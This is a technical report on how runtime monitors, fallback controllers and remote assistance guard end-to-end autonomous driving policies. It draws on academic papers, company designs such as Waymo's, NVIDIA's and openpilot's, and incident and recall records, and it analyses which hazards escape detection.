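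Sinha and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, not on cars. In one test, a drone lost its camera-based position estimate while landing. The fallback-safe controller aborted the landing and flew the drone up into open space, while an ordinary controller crashed it. In another, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was forbidden, such as a busy road. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone and crossed only when it had found a plan that could end safely on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure had to land the drone on the strip. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how well a real alarm would work.

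The third test used a real monitor on an aircraft taxiing along a simulated runway. The network guiding the aircraft was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, so rain, snow or darkness could make its estimates unreliable. An autoencoder supplied the warning signal, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With the risk limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. The aircraft would have failed without the fallback in more than 80% of the runs where it took over, and the remaining stops were unnecessary.

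A car could apply the same principle at a railway crossing by staying off the tracks until it could clear them without cameras. The requirement would also limit its speed on ordinary roads. Suppose a car in the middle of a straight lane is pointing two degrees off course when its cameras fail. If it brakes at 5 m/s² from 50 km/h, it travels 19 metres and drifts 0.7 metres sideways before stopping. From 80 km/h, it drifts 1.7 metres. With 0.8 metres to spare on each side, the car could go no faster than about 54 km/h to stay in its lane.

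Traffic makes the recovery set harder to define. The simulated runway was empty, but on a road another vehicle can hit a car that has stopped in its lane. The method also needs an estimate, with a known error limit, of the car's position and surroundings. A strict end-to-end policy doesn't provide one, so engineers would have to add a separate perception system.

### Tolerating small deviations

Sinha and colleagues limit what the car may do even when nothing is wrong. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) instead addresses monitors that intervene over harmless deviations. It combines two checks on a controller that steers a car from one waypoint to the next.

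The long-term check tests whether the car can still reach the next waypoint at a suitable speed. It runs very quickly during driving because Lin and colleagues used a theorem prover to derive simple arithmetic conditions in advance. But it uses only the waypoint's position relative to the car and doesn't account for the edge of the road. The short-term check uses reachable sets to test whether the car could leave the road or hit an obstacle in the next few moments.

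The results of the two checks place the car in one of three zones:

- Green: the car passes both checks, and the learned controller drives.
- Yellow: the car fails only the long-term check. The learned controller still drives, while the monitor looks for a state to which the car could return.
- Red: the car fails the short-term check, and the fallback takes over.

The monitor looks for a state the car can return to. It starts from the last state that passed both checks and tries steering and speed commands close to the last good command. Of the resulting states that pass both checks, it stores the one nearest to the waypoint. If the car enters the red zone, a model predictive controller tries to return the car to the last stored state.

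Lin and colleagues tested the system on a simulated racing car controlled by a small neural network. On an L-shaped track, the long-term check raised alarms even though the car followed the centre line well. Some came just after the car had passed a waypoint, and others when it was gently correcting a large deviation. The short-term check raised none, so the fallback never intervened. On two tracks with unfamiliar bends, the car left the track when the network drove alone but stayed on it with the monitor and fallback. In another test, the car passed three moving obstacles without a collision, and the fallback helped it past the first.

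The network received the car's errors in position, heading and speed instead of camera images, so these results are little evidence about perception failures. The fallback is also less certain to work than the one in fallback-safe control, because the monitor may find no safe state to store and Lin and colleagues have not proved that their model predictive controller always finds a solution. Their main contribution is the yellow zone, which lets a policy correct a minor lapse by itself.

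### Changing the policy instead of replacing it

*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing without a fixed fallback. When the planner is uncertain, Centaur adjusts the planner's network and uses the improved plan.

The main tests use Hydra-MDP, an end-to-end planner that scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. Centaur takes 100 of these paths and groups them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group, converts the totals to shares *p*ᵢ that sum to 1, and calculates the entropy:

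*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The entropy is zero if one direction has the whole score, and 1.61 if all five directions have equal scores. Centaur then uses the previous four frames to make one small training update that lowers the entropy. The update changes only the part of the network that scores paths, not the part that interprets the sensor data.

Sima and colleagues also used entropy as an alarm, with a threshold of 0.8. The alarm detected 63% of the frames on which the planner failed completely. An even split between two directions gives an entropy of only 0.69, so a planner undecided between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right would not set it off.

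For comparison, a fallback layer used the 20 paths with the best average scores. When the planner's uncertainty passed a threshold, the layer replaced the chosen path with the closest of these 20. The table shows scores out of 100 on 12,146 frames from real drives. The time-to-collision score reflects how well the path avoids near-collisions.

| Response to uncertainty | At-fault collisions avoided | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
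|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Fallback layer | 99.7 | 98.9 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver's path | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Centaur achieved nearly the same safety scores as the fallback layer while making over eight times as much progress. But the fallback was weak. Its overall score of 65 was only slightly above the roughly 58 that the scoring formula would give a car that never moved and caused no collision.

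The fallback also seems to have been active far more often than its alarm justified. The detection results for this version imply that the alarm flagged about a third of the frames. If the car had followed its normal path on the rest, its progress score could hardly have fallen below 55. The actual score of 10 suggests that the fallback was almost always in control. The experiment shows that a badly adjusted fallback can make a car useless, but it doesn't show that Centaur is better than a good fallback.

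Hand-written corrections can also make driving more dangerous. In the same kind of test, UniAD's step for shifting its path away from predicted obstacles lowered its overall score from 83.4 to 75.2 and its collision score from 97.8 to 95.4.

Centaur raised the overall score from 56 to 74 on 229 especially difficult frames, but on the 11 that involved giving way, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 72 to 59. That is a very small sample, but mistakes in giving way are among the most serious. Centaur also can't correct a planner that is confident but wrong, which may happen when the planner has missed the pedestrian behind the van.

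All these tests used recorded scenes in which other road users didn't react, and Centaur never controlled a car. Adjusting the network while driving also slows planning. With TransFuser, a lighter planner, a version of the method increased the time per plan from 103 to 154 milliseconds, while a fallback layer increased it to 110. Adjusting the network also makes monitoring harder, because engineers can't test every version in advance. Since each update makes the planner more certain, low uncertainty afterwards is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

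### When many cars need help at once

Remote assistance can resolve situations that the car's software can't, but only if someone is available to help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before continuing.

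The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overcrowded streets. Waymo then paused service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's staff answer questions from the driving software. A small rise in the number of questions can cause long delays. For example, ten people who each take 30 seconds to answer a question can handle 20 a minute. If 25 a minute arrive, 100 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and a new question will take five minutes to reach the front of the queue.

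The link to the staff can fail as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Still, the combination is a common-cause failure, because the event that made the cars need help could also have stopped them from getting it.

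Stalled cars can also block each other, as some robotaxis did, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

This incident does not show a failure of a strict end-to-end policy either. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be how the company managed its operations, not the cars' software. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its solution is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In other fleets too, a fallback that works for one car may fail when hundreds use it at once.

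### The harm from needless braking

Even one unnecessary stop can cause a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with another car one second behind it, and a false alarm makes it brake at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at about 38 km/h. If the first car had braked at 3 m/s², the second could have stopped in time by braking at 8 m/s² after the same delay.

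A graded response reduces this risk. The car can brake gently at the first alarm and brake hard only if the next few frames confirm the danger. At 50 km/h, waiting 0.2 seconds for confirmation loses 2.8 metres, and braking gently during the wait recovers about one of them. The driver behind also sees the brake lights sooner. A rear-facing sensor can help determine how hard the car brakes, but it should never stop the car from braking for a pedestrian.

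Cars that stop and stay there cause other kinds of harm. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief told regulators that robotaxis had stopped in front of fire stations and frozen at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, she had documented 55 cases of interference with emergency crews that year. A stationary robotaxi may keep its passengers safe while delaying an ambulance, and a test that counts only the car's own collisions would miss the delay.

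### When the policy may drive again

Unless every alarm ends the trip, the fallback has to return control at some point. The systems described above have very different rules for when this happens. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the fallback keeps control until the end of the run. Lin and colleagues let the learned controller resume as soon as its proposed command passes the short-term check. Argus waits for 20 hazard-free frames in a row (one second of simulated time).

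Returning control to the policy too soon can make the car switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. Suppose the policy would pass a parked van at 40 km/h and the fallback slows the car to 20. At that speed the monitor detects no danger, so the policy takes over and accelerates until the alarm sounds again. The repeated braking is uncomfortable for passengers and confusing for the driver behind. Switching is more dangerous when the two systems plan different maneuvers. If the policy starts to overtake the van and the fallback then brakes to stop behind it, the car may end up partly in the oncoming lane.

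Engineers can prevent much of this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the fallback might take over when the car has less than two metres of stopping distance to spare, and return control only after the car has had at least five metres to spare for several seconds. Engineers can also limit the number of takeovers, so that a car that needs three within a minute ends its trip at the next safe place.

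The right rule also depends on what caused the alarm. If a pedestrian stepped into the road, the policy can usually resume once she has crossed. If a camera is blocked, a checker that uses the same camera may be unable to detect hazards, so the car has to confirm that the camera works again before relying on a run of hazard-free frames. After a collision, the sensors may not show what is under or against the car, so a person should check before it moves at all.

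## What do companies put around their end-to-end drivers?

Companies that build learned drivers disclose much less about their monitors than academic researchers do. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves or from journalists who rode in their cars. Openpilot is the exception, because anyone can read its safety code.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, so the car has to handle its own failures. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects using a single network to turn pixels into steering commands because its decisions are hard to understand. The company has added what it calls an independent validation layer, a separate AI-based system that checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law. It acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

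Waymo's backstop may provide a weaker guarantee than it appears to. A limit on braking can be a simple formula, but whether a path risks a collision depends on where other people will go. Waymo says the backstop draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers can't prove such components correct the way they could with the 32-line monitor in *Certified Control*.

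Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the driver itself. One part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a set of objects and learned vectors. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to turn around, which a check for free space would not do. A decoder uses the results from both parts to produce maps, predictions of what other road users will do, paths for the car, and signals for validating those paths.

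Waymo trains the whole network end to end, but the network still outputs readable objects and road features while the car drives. That makes it a structured policy, and Waymo says these outputs help check safety on the road.

In Waymo's system, the decoder that produces the path also produces signals for checking it, so the check may not be independent. If the validation layer relied only on those signals, it would miss any pedestrian the driver had missed. RiskMonitor had this problem with UniAD. Using cameras, lidar and radar together makes a miss less likely, because the lidar and radar still work when there is mud on a camera, but the network that combines their data can still make errors. Waymo doesn't specify how much of the layer's perception is separate from the driver's, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

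Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. This figure covers the whole service, including the maps, sensors and remote staff, so the layer that checks the driver's paths could account for much of the reduction or none of it. To measure that layer's contribution, Waymo would have to publish how often it rejects a path and how many of the rejected paths would have led to a crash.

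Waymo also has a Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations so that engineers can correct it. The company says that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo adapts the driver, the Critic and the simulator from the same model, so all three may share some blind spots.

### NVIDIA's two drivers

NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two driving systems at the same time. One is an end-to-end policy. The other has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. NVIDIA calls this second system the classical safety stack and describes it as safety-certified.

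Accounts differ on what NVIDIA's learned driver outputs. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying the company trained its Alpamayo model "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post, who rode in the car with Ali Kani, the head of NVIDIA's automotive team, reports that the model outputs a path. A path would be much easier to check than actuation commands. Se adds that the open Alpamayo models are mainly for research and for training the smaller model that runs in the car.

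NVIDIA uses the name Halos for its entire safety programme, from chips and simulation to an inspection laboratory, but in Se's interview the name also referred to the classical safety stack alone.

There are at least three descriptions of how the car chooses between the two systems:

- Confidence: Huang says that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when it isn't very confident, according to TechInformed (2026).
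- Veto: the classical stack blocks a plan that breaks a rule. In the example given to Se, the learned driver sees a gap and wants to turn right at a red light, but the classical stack enforces a ban on turning.
- Comparison: the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the learned driver's. This comes from a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice-president, as reported in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).

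A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" going to the car's controls. It also includes safety guardrails and a signal for anomalies and uncertainty.

Suppose that in the parked-van example, the learned driver confidently plans to continue at 40 km/h, while the classical stack has detected the pedestrian. A rule based only on the learned driver's confidence would let the car continue, but a veto would stop it. The result of a comparison would depend on how heavily it weighs safety against comfort, since an emergency stop is very uncomfortable. If the classical stack instead mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the veto would cause a needless stop. Se noticed a little "ghost braking" during her ride, but she doesn't say which system caused it.

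Quartz describes a further check in which the system runs ten short simulations of what might happen next for every input, and the car commits to a move when at least eight of them show that it is safe. If the simulations were independent and equally likely to favour either of two moves, eight or more would favour the same one only about 11% of the time, so the check should detect indecision fairly well. But if all ten start from the same error about the street, they can all show a dangerous move to be safe.

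Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the second stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. That redundancy is limited in the CLA, which has ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors but no lidar, and runs both stacks on one Orin chip. Radar can help when a camera is dirty, but if the chip fails, both stacks fail and only the human is left to drive.

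NVIDIA treats that as acceptable at Level 2, where the human is responsible. Kani told Quartz that a Level 2 car is telling its driver "you cannot trust me". He says Level 4 will require more computing power and more varied sensors, including lidar. NVIDIA's planned Level 4 design, Hyperion 10, has 14 cameras, nine radars, a lidar and two computers, so the car could keep operating if one computer failed.

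The public figures don't measure how well the car chooses between the two systems. The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, but that rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. Certificates for NVIDIA's operating system and development process don't show how often the classical stack detects the learned driver's mistakes. Xinzhou Wu, another NVIDIA executive, told Quartz that human drivers take over about as often as in Tesla's supervised system, but he gave no numbers.

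### Wayve's case against hybrids

Wayve, which develops driving software for car manufacturers, wants to make the end-to-end system itself safe. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees that at a simple level the system is a very large network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. He doesn't expect more data alone to eliminate the network's errors. He says the architecture must be functionally safe and allow Wayve to build a "robust behavioral safety case", while still learning end to end.

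Functional safety and a behavioural safety case are different requirements. In car engineering, functional safety concerns hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a program that stops responding. Engineers can deal with many of these by duplicating hardware and using timers that detect a frozen program, without understanding the network. A behavioural safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the car will drive safely when its equipment works. A network may overlook a pedestrian without any such fault, so the behavioural case has to cover that failure. Kendall doesn't tie his claim to a particular monitor or fallback for such failures.

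He is sceptical of systems that combine a learned driver with a rules-based one, because he thinks they often have the weaknesses of both or simply add cost and complexity. UniAD's hand-written step for avoiding obstacles lowered its score in the tests by Sima and colleagues, but Argus, which also uses hand-written rules, greatly improved TCP's driving. Neither result settles the argument, because the value of the extra layer seems to depend on how well it works.

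Kendall also thinks it is naive to expect engineers to trace each action of a complex intelligent machine to one line of code. That is a reasonable answer to critics who demand a full explanation of every decision, but a weaker argument against independent checkers, which can work without one.

Some caution can come from the network itself. Kendall says that Wayve's car slows down in fog and edges forward at junctions where its view is blocked. A separate monitor might trigger similar behaviour, but here it depends on the network recognising the problem. If the network misjudges the fog, nothing else in this arrangement would slow the car down.

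Wayve trains its model for cars with cameras alone and for cars that also have radar and lidar. In a camera-only car, an independent checker would have to use cameras too, unless the manufacturer installed other sensors for it.

### Tesla's attempts to recover

Tesla describes its Full Self-Driving software as supervised, so a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The Drive reported in January 2026 that some errors used to make the software shut down and hand control to the driver at once, but that with a newer feature, "Take Over Immediately" Recovery, it keeps trying to recover by itself (Hurd, 2026, *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*).

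Software that can resume driving within a second is safer than software that does nothing while it waits for the driver, because at 100 km/h a car travels 83 metres in the three seconds a surprised driver might need to take control. But Hurd's report doesn't explain which errors trigger the feature or what controls the car during an attempt. The type of error matters because a program that crashes may work perfectly after a restart, but if the network can't interpret something, another attempt with the same sensors may fail in the same way.

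On a drive from Los Angeles to New York, the feature activated twice and recovered both times, according to Alex Roy, who took part. This is the only performance evidence in the report, and two successes are too few to estimate the feature's reliability. If it worked only 22% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of it succeeding both times.

The feature also changes what Tesla's other results mean. The trip counted as a drive without a human takeover, although the software twice encountered errors that would previously have required a takeover. If engineers count only takeovers, a new version can appear to make fewer errors when it has only become better at recovering from them. A useful record would count errors, recoveries and takeovers separately.

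Tesla had also begun running robotaxis in Austin without safety staff inside. Hurd reports that staff followed in other cars. They could presumably notice strange behaviour, but Hurd doesn't say whether they could brake the robotaxi, or how quickly. They would also have had a worse view of what was directly in front of the robotaxi than someone inside it.

### Openpilot's separate firmware

Openpilot is comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. Its release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, describe a driving policy that comma.ai trained entirely in a learned simulator. The policy is a small network that predicts the car's next actions from the last two seconds of driving, seen at five frames a second. It can control speed as well as steering in what comma.ai calls Experimental mode. Otherwise, openpilot controls speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for the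 car in front.

Another network still predicts lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, but openpilot only displays these outputs, except for a fallback that uses the prediction of the car ahead. A lane-line check like the one in the earlier version of *Certified Control* would therefore no longer show that the steering was correct, even if it confirmed that the displayed lines were.

comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* sets two requirements for openpilot. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by braking or pressing a button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The safety code enforces these requirements without trying to judge the scene. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the enforcement happens on a separate microcontroller called the panda, which sits between openpilot's main computer and the car. The panda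 passes on control commands only while the driver has cruise control switched on, and blocks them immediately when the driver brakes.

The panda also limits the commands. At the maximum permitted steering, the car moves one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, which corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s² (from *a* = 2*d*/*t*²). A car with 0.8 metres to spare would leave its lane in about 0.8 seconds. A driver holding the wheel may well be able to resist in time, but after 1.5 seconds the car would be nearly three metres off course. The limit therefore protects an attentive driver much better than a distracted one, which is why openpilot also uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

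In 2018, comma.ai limited openpilot's braking to 3.5 m/s², which reduces the danger to cars behind if the network brakes for no reason but lengthens the stopping distance in an emergency. With the same 0.3-second delay as before, a car travelling at 40 km/h would need about 21 metres to stop at that rate. Even if openpilot reacted at once to the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car would hit her at about 9 km/h unless the driver braked harder.

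If openpilot overlooked the pedestrian, the panda would not raise an alarm, because a command to keep driving straight is well within the panda's limits. Comma.ai reasons that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system, because the driver is supposed to be in charge. The company can therefore claim that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. This claim is plausible for the two requirements comma.ai has chosen, but neither requires the system to notice a pedestrian.

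An advantage of this design is that outsiders can test it. Because the safety checks compare commands with fixed thresholds, comma.ai can test values just above and below each one. comma.ai also uses mutation testing, in which a program introduces errors into the safety code to see whether the tests catch them. Version 0.11 cut the time this takes from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. Developers who change the safety code in their own version of openpilot must keep the full set of tests and may not use the openpilot trademark.

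### Comparing the designs

| System | Driver's output | What watches it | What takes over | Performance evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Path | Separate AI-based validation layer | Not specified | Crash rate of the whole service |
| NVIDIA in the CLA | Path, according to Se | Classical stack and evaluator | Classical stack or human driver | Safety rating of the whole car |
| Wayve | Motion | Not specified | Not specified | None for a monitor |
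| Tesla, supervised | Not specified | Error detection and human driver | Repeated recovery attempts or human driver | Two recoveries on one trip |
| Openpilot | Steering and, in one mode, speed | Firmware limits, driver camera and human driver | Human driver | Public code and tests, but no detection rate |

Waymo keeps readable objects inside its learned driver, while NVIDIA runs a separate classical stack with readable stages. NVIDIA's classical stack could be more independent because it doesn't need the learned driver's list of objects. But Waymo's sensors are more varied than those in the NVIDIA-equipped CLA. Shared sensors and a shared interpretation of the scene can each lead to a common-cause failure, and neither company has published enough to show which is the bigger problem in its cars.

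Openpilot's firmware avoids both problems by not using perception at all. It can stop a violent steering command even if every camera has failed, but it relies on the policy and the driver to detect hazards. NVIDIA's classical stack can do more without human help, but it still needs a driver as the final fallback, which a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel doesn't have.

Public records of human takeovers don't fill the gap in the evidence. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, along with information on when safety drivers took control. But a safety driver may take over because the policy made a mistake, because the monitor raised a false alarm, or as a precaution. There is also no takeover to report when a monitor corrects a dangerous path and the safety driver does nothing.

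## Which hazards escape the monitors, and why?

Detecting a hazard is only one of the things that have to go right. The sensors have to register it, a rule or training label has to class it as dangerous, the monitor has to recognise it in time, and the fallback has to have a safe response left. Coverage is the product of the success rates at these steps:

coverage = *s* × *r* × *t* × *f*

The sensors register a share *s* of hazards, and a share *r* of those match a rule or label. The monitor recognises a share *t* of the matching hazards in time, and the fallback can still resolve a share *f* of the recognised ones. Coverage is the product of these four shares, so if each is 90%, coverage is 66%. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 73%, because each of the other three steps would still lose 10% of the hazards that reach it.

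### Hazards that the sensors don't register

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software relies on cameras alone, and a detection system is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is impaired. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated nine crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either didn't detect the impairment or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

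The warning system presumably judges visibility from the same camera images, so glare that hides a vehicle can also keep the system from reporting the glare. Tesla's own analysis suggests that an updated warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA has moved on to a more detailed engineering analysis, so these concerns are preliminary.

Radar or lidar would help against glare, but neither reliably detects a person completely hidden behind a van. *FlowR2A* (2026), which presents an end-to-end planner, reports a related failure. The planner's path hit a car that became visible only partway through the manoeuvre and that the perception network missed.

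### Hazards that match no rule

When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car should go. A monitor whose rules cover only the traffic light will approve waiting and reject going, even if the camera has a clear view of the officer.

After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, four or five Waymo robotaxis held up ambulances at a junction. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave them on. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff. City first responders told a council committee that autonomous cars had also disregarded officers directing traffic on other occasions, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

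Engineers could add a rule about obeying officers, but the monitor would then have to understand gestures. Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested models without special training for the task. They classified traffic gestures with F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that used experts' descriptions. Newer models may do better. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) still describes images alone as too unreliable for safety-critical decisions about gestures, though it seems to rely on the same pilot data.

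In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) says emergency scenes are not "edge cases". The agency has documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones.

A rule also has to be given enough priority. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi detected flood water that might have been too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In May, seven robotaxis drove between cones into motorway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A lane closed by cones may be empty, so a monitor that checks only for free space, like the lidar monitor in *Certified Control*, could approve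 the path. Neither recall report mentions Waymo's validation layer, so it is unclear whether that layer approved these paths.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested what happens when a monitor has no rule for a fault. They used a simplified motorway simulator in which the car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before running out of fuel. They corrupted the planner's commands so that the car would skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel, although such commands can be safe for the next few seconds.

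| Monitor | Runs in which it detected the mission fault | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex monitor of immediate safety | 0% | 44% |
| Mission rules, checked against the current state | 41% | 44% |
| Safety and mission rules, checked several steps ahead | 59% | 73% |

The Simplex monitor could not detect any of the mission faults, because it checked for collisions and unsafe driving but not for checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The experiment is therefore more an illustration of a missing rule than evidence of how often real monitors lack one. The current-state monitor is more informative because it had the right rules. It noticed many of the faults, but often only after the mission was in trouble, so it rescued no more missions than having no monitor.

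Tsai and Hariri mainly used a rule-based planner, but a small test with a learned one gave a similar result. The learned planner's success rate rose from 28% to 75% with the forward-looking monitor, but was 25% with a monitor of immediate safety. The added rules protect only against faults that someone has thought of. A monitor with a map of restricted areas wouldn't detect that firefighters had closed a street five minutes earlier.

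### Hazards that leave too little time or grip

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when another, travelling at 70 km/h, cuts in 10 metres ahead. The gap closes at 8.3 metres a second, so the cars would collide in 1.2 seconds. To avoid the collision, the first car must be braking at 8 m/s² about half a second before then. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, which leaves the monitor less than 0.4 seconds to detect the danger. With its camera-based perception, Argus would need about 1.5 seconds to process the four hazardous frames it waits for.

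The monitor could gain time by recognising the other car's sideways movement before the car crosses the lane marking, but drivers also drift within their lanes without cutting in. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, does not require the system to avoid a collision when a cut-in comes too late, so a system may comply and still be in a crash that injures people. In the 2021 text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the duty to avoid a collision applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a defined reference point and enough time remains, given the difference in speed.

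On an icy road, even a prompt alarm may be too late. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 100 metres to stop, including a 0.3-second delay before braking. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the alarm sounds at once, the car still hits her at about 40 km/h. On a dry road, it would have stopped with more than 20 metres to spare. On the ice, it could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at 31 km/h or less when she stepped out. A monitor that checks only for predicted collisions would not have flagged the higher speed while the street was empty.

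The fallback can also be too weak for the situation. In all 30 runs that still failed with Tsai and Hariri's forward-looking monitor, the fallback activated but could not prevent the failure. The monitor detected the fault late or not at all in only nine of those runs.

Some situations have no good response. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to design attacks in which another vehicle steers into a planner's path. For 15% of the attacks, there was no escape that began after a one-second reaction delay and stayed at least four metres from the attacker. This figure doesn't estimate the share of real crashes that are unavoidable, because the search looked for dangerous encounters and a car can pass another safely with much less than four metres between them.

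### Has the policy missed the pedestrian, or does it mean to yield?

An opaque policy makes it harder to recognise a hazard in time, because the monitor cannot determine whether the policy has already detected it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) point out in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that the monitor of a "black box" can react only to hazardous actions, not to the internal errors that lead to them.

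When a policy outputs only steering and speed commands, those commands may not show whether it has missed a hazard or just hasn't started braking yet. For example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 30 metres ahead. A policy that has detected her and plans to brake comfortably at 3 m/s² can keep its speed for another 0.85 seconds, and until then its commands are the same as those of a policy that has missed her. The fallback, which brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, has to start within 1.6 seconds, so for more than half of the available time, the lack of braking doesn't show whether the policy has detected her.

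Without a readable object list, the monitor can't immediately check whether the policy has detected the pedestrian. It must either wait to see whether the policy brakes or take over before it's clear whether the policy will yield. Waiting leaves about 0.75 seconds to detect that the policy isn't braking and confirm the alarm. Intervening early makes the car brake in many situations that the policy would have handled.

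A policy that outputs a path removes much of this ambiguity. At 40 km/h, a three-second path extends about 33 metres, so if the plan is to yield to the crossing pedestrian, the points along the path should already be getting closer together. An independent checker can then use their spacing to determine whether a stop is planned.

But a path shows only what the policy plans to do, not what it would do if something changed. If the pedestrian is standing at the kerb, a policy that has detected her and predicts that she will wait may plan the same path straight past her as a policy that hasn't detected her. The difference matters only if she steps out, because only the first policy is ready to brake. If one person in 1,000 at the kerb steps out, a monitor that stopped the car for all of them would make 999 unnecessary stops for each necessary one.

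### When readable modules are wrong or ignored

Readable modules help less if the object list is wrong or the planner doesn't use it. Seyam and colleagues examined collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner with readable detections, in the NeuroNCAP simulator. They counted the other vehicle as detected if the policy's own perception found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. The policy had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions. For SparseDrive, the figure was 95.8%.

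The object list is still useful, but the monitor can't conclude from it alone that the planned path is safe. In scenarios with an oncoming vehicle, DiffusionDrive crashed in 56% of the runs in which it had detected the vehicle and in 79% of the small number in which it hadn't (calculated from the breakdown in Seyam and colleagues). A missing object is a good reason to raise the alarm early, but the monitor still has to check that the path avoids the objects on the list.

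Seyam and colleagues call these collisions planning failures. There is good evidence that many of them were, because retraining only the planning part of DiffusionDrive on 50 generated scenes cut its collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2%. But a policy can detect a vehicle and still predict its movements incorrectly, and their criterion also allows a policy to miss the vehicle at the critical moment.

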